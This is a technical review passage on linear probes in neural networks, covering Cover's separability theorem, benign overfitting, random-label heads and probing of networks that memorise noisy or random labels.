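The depth at which probe accuracy peaks varies. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), accuracy peaked between 21% and 52% of depth in six models and then fell by 0.07 to 0.12. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that scores on several kinds of task rose, fell and then recovered near the end of the network. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), accuracy in GPT-2 rose steadily with depth.

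Some of this variation comes from the labels, even within one model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes on Qwen3-1.7B that distinguished refusals from wrong answers were most accurate at the deepest block, while probes for whether an answer was correct did best in the middle of the network.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran the largest comparison, with more than 144,000 linear probes on nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families and 24 text classification tasks. They point out that where a probe attaches within a layer matters, as well as the layer's depth. Moving the probe from the last layer's output to the output of the layer at 60% of depth raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average, and lowered it in one model.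 Probing the activations at that depth after a rescaling step, just before the layer's feedforward part, gave gains of 2.0 to 3.5 points in every model. The group chose this position after seeing the test results, so the gains on new tasks may be smaller.

The best layer to probe varies more among image models. Skean and colleagues found that probe accuracy on ImageNet rose up to the last layer in four of five models. The fifth was trained to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token, and they attributed the difference to that training method. Odonnat and colleagues tested 18 datasets and found that middle layers did better on some of them, such as hand-drawn sketches, even in models trained by other methods. Choosing the probe's position well helped more on datasets that were less like the model's training images.

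Another experiment by Odonnat and colleagues directly supports Alain and Bengio's explanation. They probed an image model on a dataset unlike its original training data, and probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers. After they trained the model on that dataset, accuracy rose all the way to the final layers. The steady rise therefore depends on training the network and the probe on matching labels. For a network trained on corrupted labels, the explanation predicts that those labels will become easier to separate with depth, but it doesn't predict this for the true labels.

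## When a linear probe can fit any labels

A linear probe on a large layer may have enough weights to fit any labels, even random ones, but that alone does not mean it has overfitted. A probe overfits when another probe on the same layer fits the training labels less closely but makes fewer errors on new examples, scored by their true classes. The difference between the two probes' test errors measures the harm from overfitting.

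On MNIST with 80% label corruption, a probe that always predicted the correct digit would get 72% of its training labels wrong. A probe that fitted every training label would have overfitted by comparison, but its zero training error doesn't measure how much this hurts its accuracy on new digits. It might misclassify 5% of them, having recovered the true classes well despite the noise, or it might misclassify 70%.

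### Counting the splits

With two classes, a linear probe divides the activation space using a hyperplane, the d-dimensional equivalent of a straight line. It can fit a set of labels only if some hyperplane completely separates the two classes. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of the 2^N possible labellings of N points meet that condition. The result is known as Cover's theorem, after his 1965 journal article.

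The theorem requires the points to be in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. For hyperplanes through the origin, the number of separable labellings is

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

The proof adds one point at a time. Suppose a hyperplane separates the first N points. If it can do so while passing through the new point, a tiny tilt puts that point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so the first case occurs C(N, d−1) times, and

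C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

Repeating this step down to a single point gives the formula.

When N is at most d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and C(N, d) equals 2^N, so the probe can fit any labels. When N = 2d, the sum includes exactly half of the coefficients, so the probe can fit half of all labellings. Cover therefore called 2d the separating capacity.

A probe normally has a bias, the constant b, so its hyperplane need not pass through the origin. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, treat the bias as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. The probe can then fit any labels on up to d + 1 points, and half of all labellings when N = 2(d + 1). Four points in the plane, no three on a line, have C(4, 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. For the four inputs of the odd-and-even example, the probe cannot fit "odd against even" or its reverse.

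In high dimensions the change from nearly all labellings to nearly none is abrupt. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, approximates the separable share for large N as

½ [1 + erf((2d − N) / √(2N))]

where erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1. A probe on 2,048 features, plus its bias, can fit about 99.9% of the labellings of 3,900 points but only about 0.1% of the labellings of 4,300.

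Cover also explained why a perfect fit to random labels is a poor guide to the classes of new points. He called a new point ambiguous if hyperplanes that fit the training labels can put it in different classes. For large d and a randomly chosen separable labelling, almost every new point is ambiguous until N reaches 2d. After that, the ambiguous share is 1/(N/d − 1), which is still one half when N = 3d. The prediction for an ambiguous point depends on which of the fitting hyperplanes the training method finds.

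### More than two classes

Cover's formula counts labellings with two classes, but it also limits what a probe with K classes can fit. If the probe fits all the labels, then for any two classes the difference between their rows of the weight matrix W defines a hyperplane that separates them. Random labels put about 2N/K points in each pair of classes, so a perfect fit becomes very unlikely once 2N/K is well above 2(d + 1).

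A linear probe can fit the labels if a hyperplane can separate each class from all the others combined. This condition is not necessary. If three classes lie in a row along a line, no hyperplane separates the middle class from the other two, but a three-class linear probe can still fit them.

One class against the rest is a lopsided split, which is easier to achieve than an even one. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found the threshold for features that follow a Gaussian distribution. If the labels are random and a fraction q of them belong to the smaller class, separation becomes almost certain when d/N exceeds

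h = min over t of E[max(0, tY − Z)²]

Here E is the average, Z is a standard normal variable, and Y is 1 with probability q and −1 otherwise. h is 0.5 with equal classes, which agrees with Cover's result, and falls to 0.255 with a 90/10 split. In simulations with 4,000 points, Candès and Sur found the 90/10 labels separable in every trial above 0.28 and in none below 0.24.

### Which probes could fit pure noise

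Alain and Bengio warn that a probe with too many features may overfit, and they mention early Inception layers with a few million features. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. The table applies the pair limit to an early Inception layer of that size, the largest layer they list, their random subsets of 1,000 features, and the last hidden layer of the MNIST perceptron.

| Layer | Features, d | Training images | Images in two classes | Pair limit, 2(d + 1) | Can fit random labels? |
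|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Inception layer | 2 million, say | 1,281,167 | 2,562 | 4 million | Yes |
| Largest listed Inception layer | 426,320 | 1,281,167 | 2,562 | 852,642 | Yes |
| Random subset | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 2,562 | 2,002 | No |
| Last hidden layer, MNIST | 2,048 | 60,000 | 12,000 | 4,098 | No |

When a layer has more features than there are images, and the images' feature vectors are in general position, a linear probe can give the images any set of scores, whatever the number of classes.

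The second case is less obvious because there are three images for every feature. With that ratio, the probe could not fit random labels if there were two equal classes. But with 1,000 classes, each class is only 0.1% of the images, and the formula of Candès and Sur gives an h of about 0.0084, so about 11,000 features would be enough to separate every class from the rest. This layer has nearly forty times as many.

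Cutting the layer to 1,000 features removes the risk of a perfect fit, but only narrowly, because the pair limit would allow one at about 1,280 features. The MNIST layer is much further from its limit, since it would need at least 6,000 features before its probe could be expected to fit 60,000 random labels. A hyperplane in 2,048 dimensions can separate fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the labellings of 12,000 points.

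A probe with too few features to fit random labels exactly can still fit part of the noise. A least-squares probe on d features would capture about d/n of the variance in n random labels, the same rule that applies to the components in kernel PCA. With 2,048 features and 60,000 labels, that is about 3.4%, enough to raise the probe's training accuracy on ten random classes from 10% to a little over 20%.

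### What the count leaves out

Activations are rarely in general position. Some units output zero for almost every image, and others nearly duplicate each other. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, show that the number of separable labellings then lies between C(N, s) and C(N, r), where r is the number of dimensions the points span and s is the largest number such that any s of the points are linearly independent. Departures from general position can only lower the count, so the two negative answers in the table still hold, but the positive ones may not. For example, an Inception layer whose millions of features spanned only 1,000 dimensions would fit noise no better than the random subset.

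A more serious problem for memorising networks is that the table assumes labels drawn independently of the activations. At 100% corruption, Ketha and Ramaswamy's perceptron fitted all 60,000 of its random labels. Its output layer is a linear classifier on the 2,048 activations of the last hidden layer, so a linear probe with the same weights would also fit them all. By Cover's theorem, almost no labelling of the 60,000 points is linearly separable, but training moved the points until the network's own labels became one of the few that are. A linear probe would still be unable to fit a fresh set of random labels.

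Labels that depend on the features are also easier to fit than the count implies. Candès and Sur show that the threshold h falls as the dependence grows stronger. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) identifies a range in which the signal and the number of features together separate the classes, though neither would do so alone. Reed and Marks mention the simplest case, in which one hyperplane divides two well-separated clusters however many points they contain. A probe with 100% training accuracy on true labels may therefore be unable to fit noise.

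### Perfect fits that still predict well

In practice, examples of one class tend to lie together, and training methods tend to place the hyperplane midway between the classes. Cover's analysis of new points omits both tendencies, which can let a probe classify new examples well even after fitting every training label, including the wrong ones. Statisticians call this benign overfitting.

Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out the conditions for least squares. They studied the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the features along their principal directions, from largest to smallest, and let s² be the variance of the label noise. Up to a constant factor, fitting the noise adds this much to the error on new examples:

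s² (k/N + N/R), where R = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

The first k directions have large variance, and k is the smallest number for which the remaining variances add up to at least a fixed multiple of N times the largest remaining variance. R is the effective number of remaining directions, which equals their number if they all have the same variance and is smaller otherwise. The harm is slight when k is much smaller than N and R is much larger. The total variance must also be much less than N times λ₁, or the fit will shrink the true signal along with the noise.

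Under these conditions, the probe separates the classes using the few strong directions and fits each wrong label using a combination of very many weak ones. A new image's features have almost no overlap with that combination, so the wrong label hardly affects the image's score.

R can't exceed the number of features, which rules out this kind of benign overfitting for every probe in the table. N/R is at least 29 with 2,048 features and 60,000 images, and at least 0.64 with two million features and 1.28 million images. Classification tolerates more error than regression, because errors in the scores matter only when they put a wrong class above the right one. A probe that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions may therefore still fit noisy labels and classify well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

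### Penalties, early stopping and validation images

Besides removing features, a researcher can limit how the probe uses them. The usual method adds a penalty, α times the sum of the squared weights, to the training loss. For least squares, the probe then behaves roughly as if it had this many features:

m₁/(m₁ + α) + m₂/(m₂ + α) + …

where mᵢ is the sum of the squared activations along principal direction i. A strong direction counts as almost one feature and a faint one as almost none, so the penalty works like a gradual version of the cut-off in kernel PCA. It also changes which labels are within reach. Without a penalty, stretching or shrinking the activations along some direction makes no difference to which labellings are separable, because the weights can compensate. With one, labels that depend on faint directions become expensive to fit.

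Stopping training early has a similar effect, because gradient descent fits the strong directions first. Alain and Bengio did this on MNIST, using 10,000 validation images.

α can also be chosen using validation images. As with kernel PCA, neither the network nor the probe can have been trained on these images. Otherwise, a probe that fits memorised noise will look accurate on them.

The validation labels need not be correct. If someone corrupted them at random by the usual rule, a probe with true accuracy a has an expected accuracy on them of

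(1 − p)a + p/K

The better of two probes is still expected to score higher. But at 80% corruption with ten classes, the formula becomes 0.2a + 0.08, so every difference between probes shrinks to a fifth of its true size, and detecting it takes roughly 25 times as many images. At 100% corruption, every probe scores 10% on average, so validation can't be used to choose between them.

### Random label prediction heads

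All these remedies treat a probe's capacity to fit noise as a nuisance, but Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) use it as a measurement in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They train a network on correct labels and attach an extra linear classifier, or head, to predict a random label for each training image. They draw the random labels once and train only the head on them. Control tasks for probes also use random labels, but to measure how much a probe can memorise by itself.

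The main experiment used ViT-B/32, a 12-layer image transformer, and all of ImageNet. Each image received one of 100,000 random labels, so each label had about 13 images. After 90 epochs, the head on the last layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, compared with 0.001% by chance. The network itself, trained on the correct labels, fitted roughly 93% of them. The head's accuracy began to rise shortly before the network's training and test accuracy started to diverge, at around epoch 20.

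The group then put a head on every layer. The head after the first layer predicted almost none of the random labels, and accuracy rose with depth. In RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to classify questions from Yahoo! Answers, accuracy instead peaked at layer 7 of 12 and then fell.

Low accuracy early in training might just mean that the head had not had time to learn. To check, Becker and colleagues saved the network after each epoch, froze it, and trained a new head on it from the same starting weights. The new head still failed on the untrained network. They conclude that the head's later success comes from what the network has learned about individual images.

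A linear head's capacity also grows with the number of random labels, because it has one weight vector per label. When Becker and colleagues added labels on CIFAR-100, accuracy first fell because guessing became harder, then climbed to 100% as the head grew. A head with only 1,024 labels could predict them well on small subsets of the dataset but not on all 50,000 images. Becker and colleagues argue that once the head is large enough, the network determines the accuracy. Across networks of different widths, the head's accuracy correlated at 0.93 with the accuracy of the whole network when trained on random labels.

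Every layer of ViT-B/32 outputs 768 numbers per image position, so Cover's theorem gives no reason to expect the heads to do better at one depth than another. With only 13 images per label, the threshold of Candès and Sur suggests that about 200 well-spread features would be enough to fit every random label, even in an untrained network. The near-zero score after the first layer therefore probably means that the activations lie mostly along a few directions, or that ordinary training can't find the right weights in the time available. The rise with depth shows that later layers make individual images easier for a linear classifier to tell apart, but not whether the network has memorised those images in particular. Training the same heads on images the network has never seen could test this.

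The group also ran the method in reverse, penalising the network whenever the last head predicted the random labels correctly. This reduced the head's accuracy to chance. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. On ImageNet, heads on layers 2 to 6 became better at predicting the random labels, so the penalty had moved some of the memorisation to earlier layers.

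## The argument that probing a memorising network is meaningless

One objection to probing a network trained on random labels is that training shapes its activations to reproduce those meaningless labels, so we might expect a probe trained on the same labels to reproduce them too. Ketha and Ramaswamy attribute this objection to Alain and Bengio. The passage they rely on is more likely a warning about oversized probes, but the objection still deserves an answer.

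### The disputed passage

The passage comes from Alain and Bengio's discussion of layers that are too large to probe in full. They recommend using fewer features, first to save storage and second to avoid probes that overfit because they have too many features. Citing Zhang and colleagues, they note that very large models can fit random labels on ImageNet. They write that this situation should be avoided because the probe measurements would be "entirely meaningless".

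Ketha and Ramaswamy read this as a decision about which networks to study. In the first of their two papers, they write that Alain and Bengio "explicitly avoid examining memorized networks" because they thought the probes would inevitably overfit. In the second, they write more strongly that Alain and Bengio "state that they deliberately did not probe" such networks. Their quotation starts with the sentence on random labels and leaves out the remedy.

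Those middle sentences support that reading when taken alone. The "very large models" are neural networks, so the situation to avoid could well be a network that has fitted random labels. Alain and Bengio also never probed such a network.

The sentences on either side suggest a different worry, that the probe itself will memorise. The number of features a probe receives affects what the probe can fit, but not whether the network has memorised its labels. On this reading, the random-label result is a warning by analogy that if the network could fit a million random labels, the probe might too. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet network was an Inception v3, the architecture that Alain and Bengio probed. A full probe on its largest listed layer would have far more weights than the network itself.

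The remedy also makes sense only on this second reading. Using fewer features makes it harder for a probe to fit labels unrelated to the activations. It would make little difference if the network had already gathered its training images into ten tight clusters, one for each wrong label. The centres of ten clusters span at most nine dimensions, so a probe could normally still separate them with only a few dozen features.

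The dates also fit this reading. The first versions of Alain and Bengio's paper appeared in October 2016, and Zhang and colleagues published their results in November, so the remark must be a later addition and the original choice of networks cannot have been a response to those results. Alain and Bengio do not say in the passage that they considered probing a memorising network and decided against it.

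The misreading doesn't affect Ketha and Ramaswamy's experiments, but it weakens their claim that the results are "especially surprising in this context", since Alain and Bengio had not predicted the opposite.

### The argument in full

The objection can be stated without the passage:

1. A network that memorises wrong labels arranges its layers around those labels.
2. A probe trained on those layers with the same labels will fit them.
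3. The labels carry no information about the inputs.
4. The probe's score therefore measures nothing.

This argument applies only to probes trained on the network's own corrupted labels. A researcher can also train the probe on true labels or on another property of the images. *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes* (Graziani, Muller and Andrearczyk, 2019) had already used linear probes to study memorising networks.

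### Do the layers follow the wrong labels?

At the last hidden layer, the activations of all training images with the same label often converge towards a single point. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) studies this pattern, called neural collapse. With K classes, the K points also spread out until every pair is at the same angle, measured from their common centre. The cosine of that angle is −1/(K − 1), which gives about 96 degrees for ten classes.

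The paper measures how far the points have shrunk by

(1/K) × trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Σ_W describes the spread of activations within classes, Σ_B describes the spread between class averages, and † marks a generalised inverse. The value falls to zero as each class shrinks to a point.

The group replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained four-layer perceptrons and ResNet-18 networks of different widths. Wider networks tended to make fewer training errors and come closer to full collapse, and with enough width they fitted every random label. To explain why the content of the images matters so little, the paper treats the last hidden layer's activations as numbers that training can set freely, and adds penalties on large weights and activations to the cross-entropy. When the classes are equally common and there are more features than classes, every minimum of that loss is a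 collapsed arrangement.

The evidence for earlier layers is less uniform. *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* locates memorisation mostly in the deeper layers and finds the early ones barely affected. *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching* (Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also finds that deeper layers play the dominant role. But Ketha and Ramaswamy cite a 2023 study by Maini and colleagues that found memorisation in all layers, mostly due to a few units.

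Memorising doesn't strictly require a network to arrange any hidden layer around the labels. Zhang and colleagues prove this indirectly with a network that can fit any labels on n inputs using one hidden layer of n units:

c(x) = w₁ max(0, a·x − b₁) + … + wₙ max(0, a·x − bₙ)

The vector a turns each input into a number, a·x. We choose a so that these numbers all differ, sort the inputs by them, and place one threshold b just below each number. The first input then activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on. We can set w₁ to give the first input its label, then w₂ to give the second its label, and so on to the last. For 60,000 MNIST digits of 784 pixels each, the construction takes 120,784 parameters.

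The hidden layer of this network depends only on the images. All the information about the labels is in the output weights, so changing every label would not change the activations. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a network and tends to arrange the layers around the labels, but the example shows that a network can memorise its labels without this arrangement.

### Must the probe fit the same labels?

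A linear probe on the last hidden layer can copy the output layer's weights and so fit every label that the network fits. The lowest cross-entropy the probe can reach is therefore no higher than the network's.

A low cross-entropy also limits the number of errors. If a classifier gets an example wrong, some other class has at least as high a probability as the label, so the label's probability is at most one half. That example adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the total loss. Hence

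share of training examples misclassified ≤ average cross-entropy / log 2

If the network's average loss is 0.01, a linear probe trained to a loss at least as low gets no more than 1.4% of the training labels wrong. But a researcher who stops the probe early, penalises its weights or uses another kind of classifier may get a looser fit.

No such guarantee exists for earlier layers, because the network applies further nonlinear steps after them that a linear probe cannot copy. A linear probe on the raw pixels, which training never changes, cannot separate 60,000 randomly labelled MNIST images because each image has far too few pixels. The random labels become linearly separable somewhere between the pixels and the last hidden layer, and only an experiment can show where.

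### Do the labels carry no information?

Wrong labels can still be informative. If an experimenter changed every digit's label to the next digit, all the labels would be wrong, yet each would identify the true class exactly.

With random changes, the information depends on the corruption degree and on how the experimenter draws the new labels. Suppose the K classes are equally common, a share q of the labels changes, and each wrong class is equally likely. The mutual information between the true class and the training label is then

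I = log K + (1 − q) log(1 − q) + q log(q / (K − 1))

Dividing the information in a corrupted label by log K gives it as a share of the information in a correct label. Baygorrea and Gomes calculate this share for labels drawn only from the nine wrong classes. The formula also gives the share under the usual rule, which draws labels from all ten classes.

| Share of labels selected for redrawing | Information left, new label from all ten classes | Information left, new label from the nine wrong classes |
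|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62.4% | 59.2% |
| 40% | 37.3% | 32.6% |
| 60% | 18.5% | 13.5% |
| 80% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 4.6% |

Under the usual rule, the labels become uninformative only at 100% corruption. At 80%, each label still carries 5.5% of the information in a clean label, and a classifier can combine many labels. For example, among 100 images of sevens with labels corrupted at this rate, the most frequent label is correct more than 99% of the time.

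Zhang and colleagues saw the effect of this remaining information in the experiments that prompted the worry about random labels. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with label corruption levels from zero to 100%, the networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every level. Test error rose gradually, and reached the 90% expected from random guessing only as corruption approached 100%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks captured the remaining signal while fitting the noise by brute force.

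Even at 100% corruption, labels drawn only from the nine wrong classes carry some information about the true class. Baygorrea and Gomes found a little of it in their networks' predictions for test images, which held 4.0% of the information needed to identify the true class, compared with 0.2% when the labels came from all ten classes.

### Is the score empty?

A linear probe's score on its own training labels is uninformative at the last hidden layer of a network that has fitted all its labels, because the experimenter already knows that a well-trained probe will score close to 100% there. At earlier layers, the score shows how far the network has made its wrong labels linearly separable, but it doesn't measure how well the layer separates the true classes.

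For that, the experimenter scores the probe on new images with true labels. Memorised noise cannot help the probe here, because the wrong label of one training image has no connection with the label of a new image. Baygorrea and Gomes make this precise with a measure of memorisation:

M_I = I(Ŷ; Ỹ | Y) / H(Ỹ | Y)

Y is the true class, Ỹ the corrupted label and Ŷ the prediction. The numerator is the information the prediction gives about the corrupted label once we know the true class, and the denominator is the most it could give. M_I equals 1 when a classifier reproduces every corrupted label. On new images with freshly corrupted labels, the true value of M_I is zero for any classifier, provided the noise depends only on the class. The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier works, so it applies to probes as well as networks.

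Their measurements on MNIST networks agree with it. The measure stayed within the range expected by chance at 93% of the scheduled checks on new images, but was above that range at 99% of the checks on training images made after memorisation had begun.

Fitting the noise can still lower the probe's score on new images by pulling its boundaries out of place. This is the harm that overfitting does, and the experiment measures how large it is. Suppose the network and the probe both train on MNIST with 80% label corruption, and the probe scores 10% on new digits. The labels contained enough information for a much better score, so the failure must lie in the layer or in the way the probe was fitted. Training a second probe on true labels would help to tell which. If the second probe scores well on the same layer, the layer still separates the digits and the first probe failed to find the boundaries.

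This measurement also helps explain why memorising networks do badly on new images. Ketha and Ramaswamy describe two possibilities. Training on wrong labels may reorganise the layers so much that the true classes are no longer easy to recover, or the layers may keep the classes separable while the network's output makes poor use of them. A probe scored on new images can distinguish these possibilities, which the network's test accuracy alone cannot do. Their probes, trained on the same corrupted labels, were usually more accurate than the network in at least one layer, except at 100% corruption.

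The objection is right in one case, when the experimenter draws every training label uniformly at random from all ten classes. Any renaming of the classes then gives an equally likely set of labels. If the training methods treat all class names alike, a network and probe trained on the renamed labels would make the same predictions under the new names. Each of the ten names is therefore equally likely to be the prediction for any new image, and the expected accuracy is exactly 10%, whatever the layer contains. To find out whether the layer still separates the digits, the experimenter needs to train the probe on labels that carry some information about the digits.

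## Probes trained on correct labels in memorising networks

Several groups had tested probes trained on correct labels in memorising networks years before Ketha and Ramaswamy published their first results in 2025. When only some of a network's training labels were wrong, the probes still predicted many of the correct labels from most layers of convolutional networks. When all the training labels were random, the probes did badly in the deeper layers, unless the network had trained on many altered copies of each image.

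### Networks trained on partly wrong labels

In the earliest of these experiments, Graziani and colleagues randomised 40% of the labels and trained two networks until they fitted every label. They trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of 4,096 units on MNIST, and a small convolutional network on ten ImageNet classes. They scored linear probes on held-out images throughout training and report that training made the classes easier to separate. This experiment is the hardest of the group to interpret, because the paper shows the accuracies only as curves and doesn't specify whether they trained the probes on correct or corrupted labels.

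In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model to one layer's activations, using a small set of correctly labelled examples. They call the model's average loss on new inputs the layer's "predictive power", although a lower value is better.

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the linear model received correct labels for 10% of the images. The group trained a four-layer perceptron, a nine-layer convolutional network and an 18-layer ResNet until they fitted almost all the noisy labels. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's own test accuracy was 84.4% at 20% uniform noise and 27.3% at 80%. The perceptron's was 51.8% and 32.5% at the same noise levels.

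At most noise levels, the linear model did better on the convolutional networks' activations than on the perceptron's. On the perceptron, it sometimes did worse than the network itself, even though it was trained on correct labels. Li and colleagues suggest that noise had damaged the perceptron's layers more. Overfitting could also have contributed, because a linear model trained on only 5,000 examples can overfit if the layer has many features.

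They attribute the difference to how well the architecture suits the task, and prove a simplified version of this claim. Suppose the true label and the noisy label both depend on the input only through some quantity h(x), and the true label is a linear function of h(x). If training a network on correct labels would produce a layer from which a linear model predicts well, training the same network on the noisy labels will too. Noise that depends only on the true class fits this description, because the network has to work out the class to predict either label.

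Noise with a different structure can destroy the useful features. In one experiment on graphs, the correct label was the largest feature value of any node, and the noisy label was the largest number of connections of any node. The linear model's error was about a tenth and a thousandth of the network's own for two networks that suited the task, but barely lower for a third whose architecture suited the noise better.

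Some earlier methods also assume that networks learn useful patterns from noisy labels. Li and colleagues cite the generative classifiers that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2019 as an example.

### Probing for something other than the training classes

A probe can also train on correct labels for classes the network never learned. Ortego, Arazo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on 100 ImageNet classes, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They then trained linear probes after each of its four blocks to recognise 25 of the other 900 classes.

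The group tested four kinds of noise. In two, they changed labels either to any of the other 99 classes with equal probability or to classes that existing networks tend to confuse with the true one. In the other two, they kept the label but replaced the image with one from outside the 100 classes, again either uniformly or according to typical confusions. The network trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and had fitted the noise by the last epoch. Its own accuracy on the 100 classes was then 82.88% with correct labels, 54.60% when 40% of the labels had been changed uniformly to other classes, and 14.12% when 80% had.

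As the noise increased, probes placed after the fourth block became less accurate. Probes placed after the first three blocks lost accuracy only at 80% uniform noise. Ortego and colleagues compared the same block at different noise levels, so the result cannot be explained by Masarczyk and colleagues' earlier finding that late layers discard details that matter for new classes even when the training labels are correct. Still, the probes may have used general features such as edges and textures. Their accuracy indicates how useful a block is for new classes, but the original 100 classes might be harder or easier to separate.

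Graziani and colleagues used linear regressions to predict properties of each image, rather than its class, from the activations. They computed these properties from the pixels, and examples include the share of blue pixels and the area of a digit. In perceptrons with six hidden layers, trained on MNIST with between 0% and 100% of the labels randomised, the regressions predicted a digit's area best from the first layer, where label noise made no difference. In deeper layers, noise reduced the share of variance that the regressions explained. The first-layer result is less impressive than it looks, because a digit's area is close to the sum of its pixel values, which a linear regression could compute directly from the pixels.

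Graziani and colleagues also trained Inception v3 on 47 categories of texture photographs with fully random labels, and tested regressions from an early block on 376 held-out photographs. For the share of cyan pixels, the mean squared error was 0.032 in the memorising network and 0.070 in a network trained on correct labels. For orange, the errors were 0.29 and 0.21, respectively. They conclude that memorising networks learn simple visual properties in their early layers and use them to fit the random labels later on.

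They support this with a comparison to an untrained network, where the errors ranged from 200,000 to 2,000,000. But predicting the average every time would give an error of about 1 or less. Errors that large mean the regression failed on new photographs, so they don't measure how much information the untrained block contained.

### Networks trained on entirely random labels

In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues gave every training image a random label. Their networks had a convolutional encoder (ResNet-18 or VGG-11) and a small perceptron, called the projector, that turned the encoder's output into a prediction. After training, they fitted linear probes to the encoder's output using the training images' correct labels, and scored the probes on correctly labelled test images.

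The networks were trained with and without data augmentation, which alters each image at random every time the network trains on it. The augmentations were crops, flips and colour changes, which kept each image's random label, and mixup. The linear probes' accuracy was as follows:

| Images and encoder | Untrained network | Random labels | Random labels with augmentation | Correct labels | Correct labels with augmentation |
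|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 43.8% | 29.8% | 77.0% | 83.9% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 40.7% | 23.9% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 18.5% | 10.3% | 44.2% | 52.3% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 | 16.9% | 12.7% | 47.5% | 51.5% | 61.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 3.7% | 4.7% | 33.9% | 39.5% | 47.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-11 | 4.4% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 33.0% | 41.3% |

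In five of the six cases without augmentation, linear probes predicted the correct classes less accurately from the network trained on random labels than from the untrained network. The probes still did better than the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10, so some class information remained linearly readable after the network had memorised 50,000 random labels.

How much class information can be recovered also depends on the probe. A nearest-neighbour probe, which finds the 20 training images with the most similar activations and takes a vote among their correct labels, scored only 12.4% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, compared with 29.8% for the linear probe. This is probably because training had moved images with the same random label close together, so an image's neighbours no longer shared its true class. A linear probe can ignore the directions that separate the random labels and use others.

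Training lowered the nearest-neighbour probe's score more at deeper layers. The score fell from 36.9% to 34.3% at the earliest layer tested, and from around 40% to 12.4% at the encoder's output. At the network's output, it was 10.5% after training.

With augmentation, the networks still fitted all the random labels of the original images, but the encoder became far more useful than an untrained one. Anagnostidis and colleagues explain this by the number of images involved. A network can memorise 50,000 images one by one, but it can't do the same for an almost endless supply of altered copies in the available training time. It has to use what the copies of one image have in common, and features that stay the same when the crop or colours change also help to tell a cat from a truck. To test this, they measured

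I = (average distance between the activations of two altered copies of an image) / (average distance between the activations of different images)

A low value of *I* means the layer mostly ignores the alterations. For ResNet-18, *I* was 0.867 before training, 0.989 after training on random labels without augmentation, and 0.680 after training on random labels with augmentation.

They also showed that, with random labels, adding other images of the same class does not help as much as adding altered copies. They grouped each of 1,000 images with 50 others of its true class and gave the whole group the first image's random label. The nearest-neighbour probe scored 12.41%, compared with 54.7% when the groups were made of ordinary alterations of the same 1,000 images. The same groups with correct labels improved the features almost as much as training on the whole dataset. Altered copies help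 with random labels because they resemble the original closely enough for the network to treat them as one image.

When the group fitted the nearest-neighbour probe to the random labels instead, it was no better than guessing throughout the encoder and became accurate only in the projector. The accuracy of the probe fitted to the correct labels collapsed at the same point. So in these networks, the encoder learned features of the images and the projector memorised the random labels.

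### Which layers hold the memorised labels

Without augmentation, the division between layers is less clear. *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) examines it in VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-100 with half the labels shuffled. At each layer, the activations of 50 images with the same label form a cloud of points. The paper measures manifold capacity, the largest number of clouds per feature dimension at which a hyperplane can separate the two groups in about half of all random splits of the clouds. If the clouds have no structure, each behaves like 50 unrelated points, and Cover's limit of two points per dimension gives a capacity of 2/50, or 0.04.

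The group sorted the training images with shuffled labels in two ways, by shuffled label and by true class. When test accuracy was at its highest, the capacity for the shuffled labels was close to 0.04 at every layer, while the capacity for the true classes rose with depth. By the end of training, the later layers had changed so that the shuffled labels were much easier to separate and the true classes were harder to separate. The earlier layers had hardly changed, and they still grouped a mislabelled cat with the other cats, even though the network had learned to output its shuffled label.

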